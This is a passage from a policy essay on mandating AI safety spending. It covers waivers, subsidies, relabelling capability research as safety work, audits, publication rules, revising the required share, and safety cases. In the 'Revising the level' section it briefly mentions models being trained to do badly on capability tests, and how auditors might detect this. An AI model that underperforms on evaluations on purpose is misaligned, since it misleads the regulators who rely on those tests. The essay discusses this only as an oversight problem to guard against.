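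Regulators will also find it hard to tell when a developer can't afford more. The invented developer makes no profit but spends $4bn a year on compute for capability research. If it applies for a waiver from $0.5bn of safety work, the regulator could fairly ask why it can't take the money from that budget. The regulator might therefore grant a waiver only if the developer agrees not to increase its capability research while the waiver lasts. Some developers would then withdraw their applications, which would suggest that they could afford the safety work.

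There is a good argument for public funding where the work benefits everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because its upfront costs are high and its benefits spill over to companies that didn't pay for it. Governments usually respond to this problem with research grants. Another option, the paper points out, is to require AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual insurer that they own together, which would in effect make them join a shared safety research venture.

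ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes tax relief on a developer's security research spending above the previous year's level, if the developer publishes the findings. This avoids paying for work the company was already doing, at least in the first year. But a developer that doubled its spending from $0.5bn to $1bn would get relief on the extra $0.5bn once, and would then have to spend more than $1bn to qualify again. A fast-growing company could also collect relief every year while spending a shrinking share of its budget on safety. And a company without taxable profit gains nothing immediately unless the government pays it in cash.

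Subsidizing safeguards for a developer's own models would encourage the wrong designs. Suppose the developer's safety costs are capped at $2bn and taxpayers cover the rest. One design would earn $3bn before safety costs and require $2bn of safeguards. Another would earn $3.5bn and require $4bn of safeguards. The developer pays $2bn either way, so it prefers the second design, which leaves it with $1.5bn instead of $1bn. Taxpayers then spend $2bn to support a model whose safeguards cost more than it earns. Without the subsidy, the developer would choose the first design.

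A halt avoids both the uncompensated risk and the subsidy. It costs the developer more than the cap was supposed to allow, but this is an objection only if the developer was entitled to the income from an unsafe model. A stronger objection is that customers lose a useful product because one company ran out of money. A partial halt can answer this by letting the developer keep selling its older models, offer the new one to a few supervised customers, or license it to a company that can afford the safeguards.

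The rule at the cap could therefore depend on the type of work. A developer that reaches the cap could get a waiver for shared research, with public grants covering some of the shortfall, but no waiver for safety work on models it wants to release.

### Checking what counts

The best evidence on how companies respond to a spending target comes from Chinese tax policy. China offered large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a set percentage of sales, which after 2008 was between 3 and 6 percent, depending on firm size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that reported research spending rose significantly, but estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabeled from other expenses. Some of the relabeled spending was administrative cost, according to a 2017 summary by Chen and colleagues.

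If the invented developer relabelled the same proportion of $2.0bn, it would do about $1.5bn of real safety work. That is $1.0bn more than now, although it would report an increase of $1.5bn. The comparison is rough because the Chinese firms were seeking a reward, while the developer would be avoiding a penalty. Capability research may also be easier to pass off as safety research than office costs are to pass off as research, since the same engineers use the same chips for capability and safety work.

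Auditors could check some of this fairly easily. Gan cites work showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Deciding whether a training run serves safety or capability takes far more judgement. If auditors caught half of all relabelling, a fine would have to exceed $1bn to make relabelling $0.5bn unprofitable, but the maximum under California's current law is $1m per violation.

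A developer can also cheat on a minimum share for customers. It could sell access to an outside firm that uses the model to produce training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors who work inside the companies.

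The group would discourage developers from relabelling capability research as safety research mainly by having them publish what they do with the required safety compute. Developers would publish the results and code of everything they ran on it, except for parts that auditors had approved for secrecy in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Safety researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capability was published. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would therefore pay for the work and give the results to its competitors.

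This arrangement removes less of the incentive than it seems to. Under a mandate, the company has to spend the compute anyway, so the cost doesn't discourage it from choosing one project over another. Suppose that one project would make every developer's training 10 percent cheaper and another would make models easier to monitor. The first gives the company no lead over its rivals, but it still cuts the company's bills. The company might choose it, and publication would then spread the advance to every developer in the world. The AI Futures Project recognizes that publication can help foreign developers. It would require companies to publish only safety research, and considers an international agreement more suitable for releasing other research secrets.

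Requiring developers to publish their code also makes some safety research less relevant, because they may run their safety experiments on an old or simplified model to protect their best methods. A technique that detects deception in that model may then fail in the one customers use. Some findings shouldn't be published at all, such as a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards, and ARI's memo allows companies to withhold material for security reasons. Each exception protects something worthwhile but also gives the developer another place to hide capability research.

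The AI Futures Project considers a different scheme competitive with this one. Research would stay private, but auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate what any capability discoveries would be worth to the company's best models. The regulator would then adjust the required share. This keeps the experiments relevant, but the auditors must be able to value discoveries whose importance the company has a strong incentive to understate. A regulator could use both schemes, with publication for work on general methods and private audits for work on the newest models.

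The checking also needs continual attention. About two decades after China's coal mines began paying into safety funds, *Research on the set-aside, use and administration for work safety expenses* (Ma, Xu and Ma, 2023) still recommended that government supervisors work with outside agencies so that companies manage the money in a standard way.

### Revising the level

Any first figure will probably be wrong, so the law should say when and how to change it. The AI Futures Project would use a combined capability score from many tests, some of them private, to help decide when to raise its safety floor from 5 to 25 percent. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

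A developer that doesn't want a higher share has a reason to make its safety research look disappointing. A law could reduce this incentive by raising the share on fixed dates unless the regulator found that the work was useless or was mostly advancing capability. Fixed dates would also give developers the notice they need before they order chips. A threshold would need a similar timetable, since developers can't plan around a cap that a regulator can change at any moment.

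Regulators would also have to decide what to find out first. In Gan's comparison of fixed rules, knowing about spillover in advance would remove the largest avoidable risk, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce that risk at all. This result assumes that the knowledge is free and perfect, but it suggests that a trial at 5 percent would be most valuable for measuring spillover.

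If safety research turns out to be less productive than expected, raising the safety share may be the wrong response. In Gan's model of three racing developers, when safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the main case, the developers put 95 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 89 percent. A regulator would then have more reason to limit capability research directly.

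### Setting the result instead

Most of these difficulties come from regulating what developers spend. A standard for how safe the system must be needs no base, no definition of safety work and no rule about relabelling. One way to apply such a standard is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. The developer writes the case, and an independent reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

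An outcome standard also limits what a developer must sacrifice, even without a cap. Suppose the invented developer expects a new model to bring in $2bn more than it costs to run, before paying for safety. If an adequate safety case costs $1.2bn, the company will pay for it and keep $0.8bn. If it costs $3bn, the company can withhold the model and forgo the $2bn. It never has to give up more than the model is worth to it, plus what it has already spent. This limit no longer protects the developer once it can't withdraw the model, and it doesn't help a company whose survival depends on the release. But unlike a tenth of revenue, the limit rises and falls with the value of the activity.

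Legislators would still have to choose a numerical limit on risk. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. This resembles what society expects of nuclear plants. The AI Futures Project's illustrative ceiling of 1 percent a month, a guess at what is achievable in a race, allows a yearly risk about a million times as high, and of a far worse event. Meeting the looser limit would reassure few people, but a developer might be unable to prove that it meets the stricter one, however much it spends.

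The method is also unproven. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that much more capable systems are safe, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work in other industries. Critics say safety cases create false confidence. Reviewers have to use judgement, so a weak case may pass, and they know less than the developers. Governments would need to spend far more on reviewers. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had a yearly budget of $10m, compared with $6.7bn for the agency that regulates food and medicines, according to the University of Oxford (2024).

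This leads to a disagreement about which kind of rule should come first. Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and add specific rules as regulators learn what works. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. The AI Futures Project would begin with simple rules on compute and move to risk ceilings once competent assessors exist. The two positions are closer than they look, because Schuett and colleagues mostly worry about rules that fix a method and then go out of date, and a required share of compute lets the company choose its method.

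The researchers who asked companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety wanted results as well as spending. Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) reports that they wanted companies to be liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. Their 2024 article in *Science* added a call for safety cases.

Both are useful because, as the AI Futures Project points out, risk assessments reward a developer for keeping its present systems safe but may do little to encourage research that will matter only for later ones. A developer could pass every review for three years and then reach a model that nobody knows how to make safe. A modest spending requirement for long-term, shared research would help encourage that research. A cap is also easiest to defend for this part of safety spending, because no developer's permission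 to release a model would depend on it.
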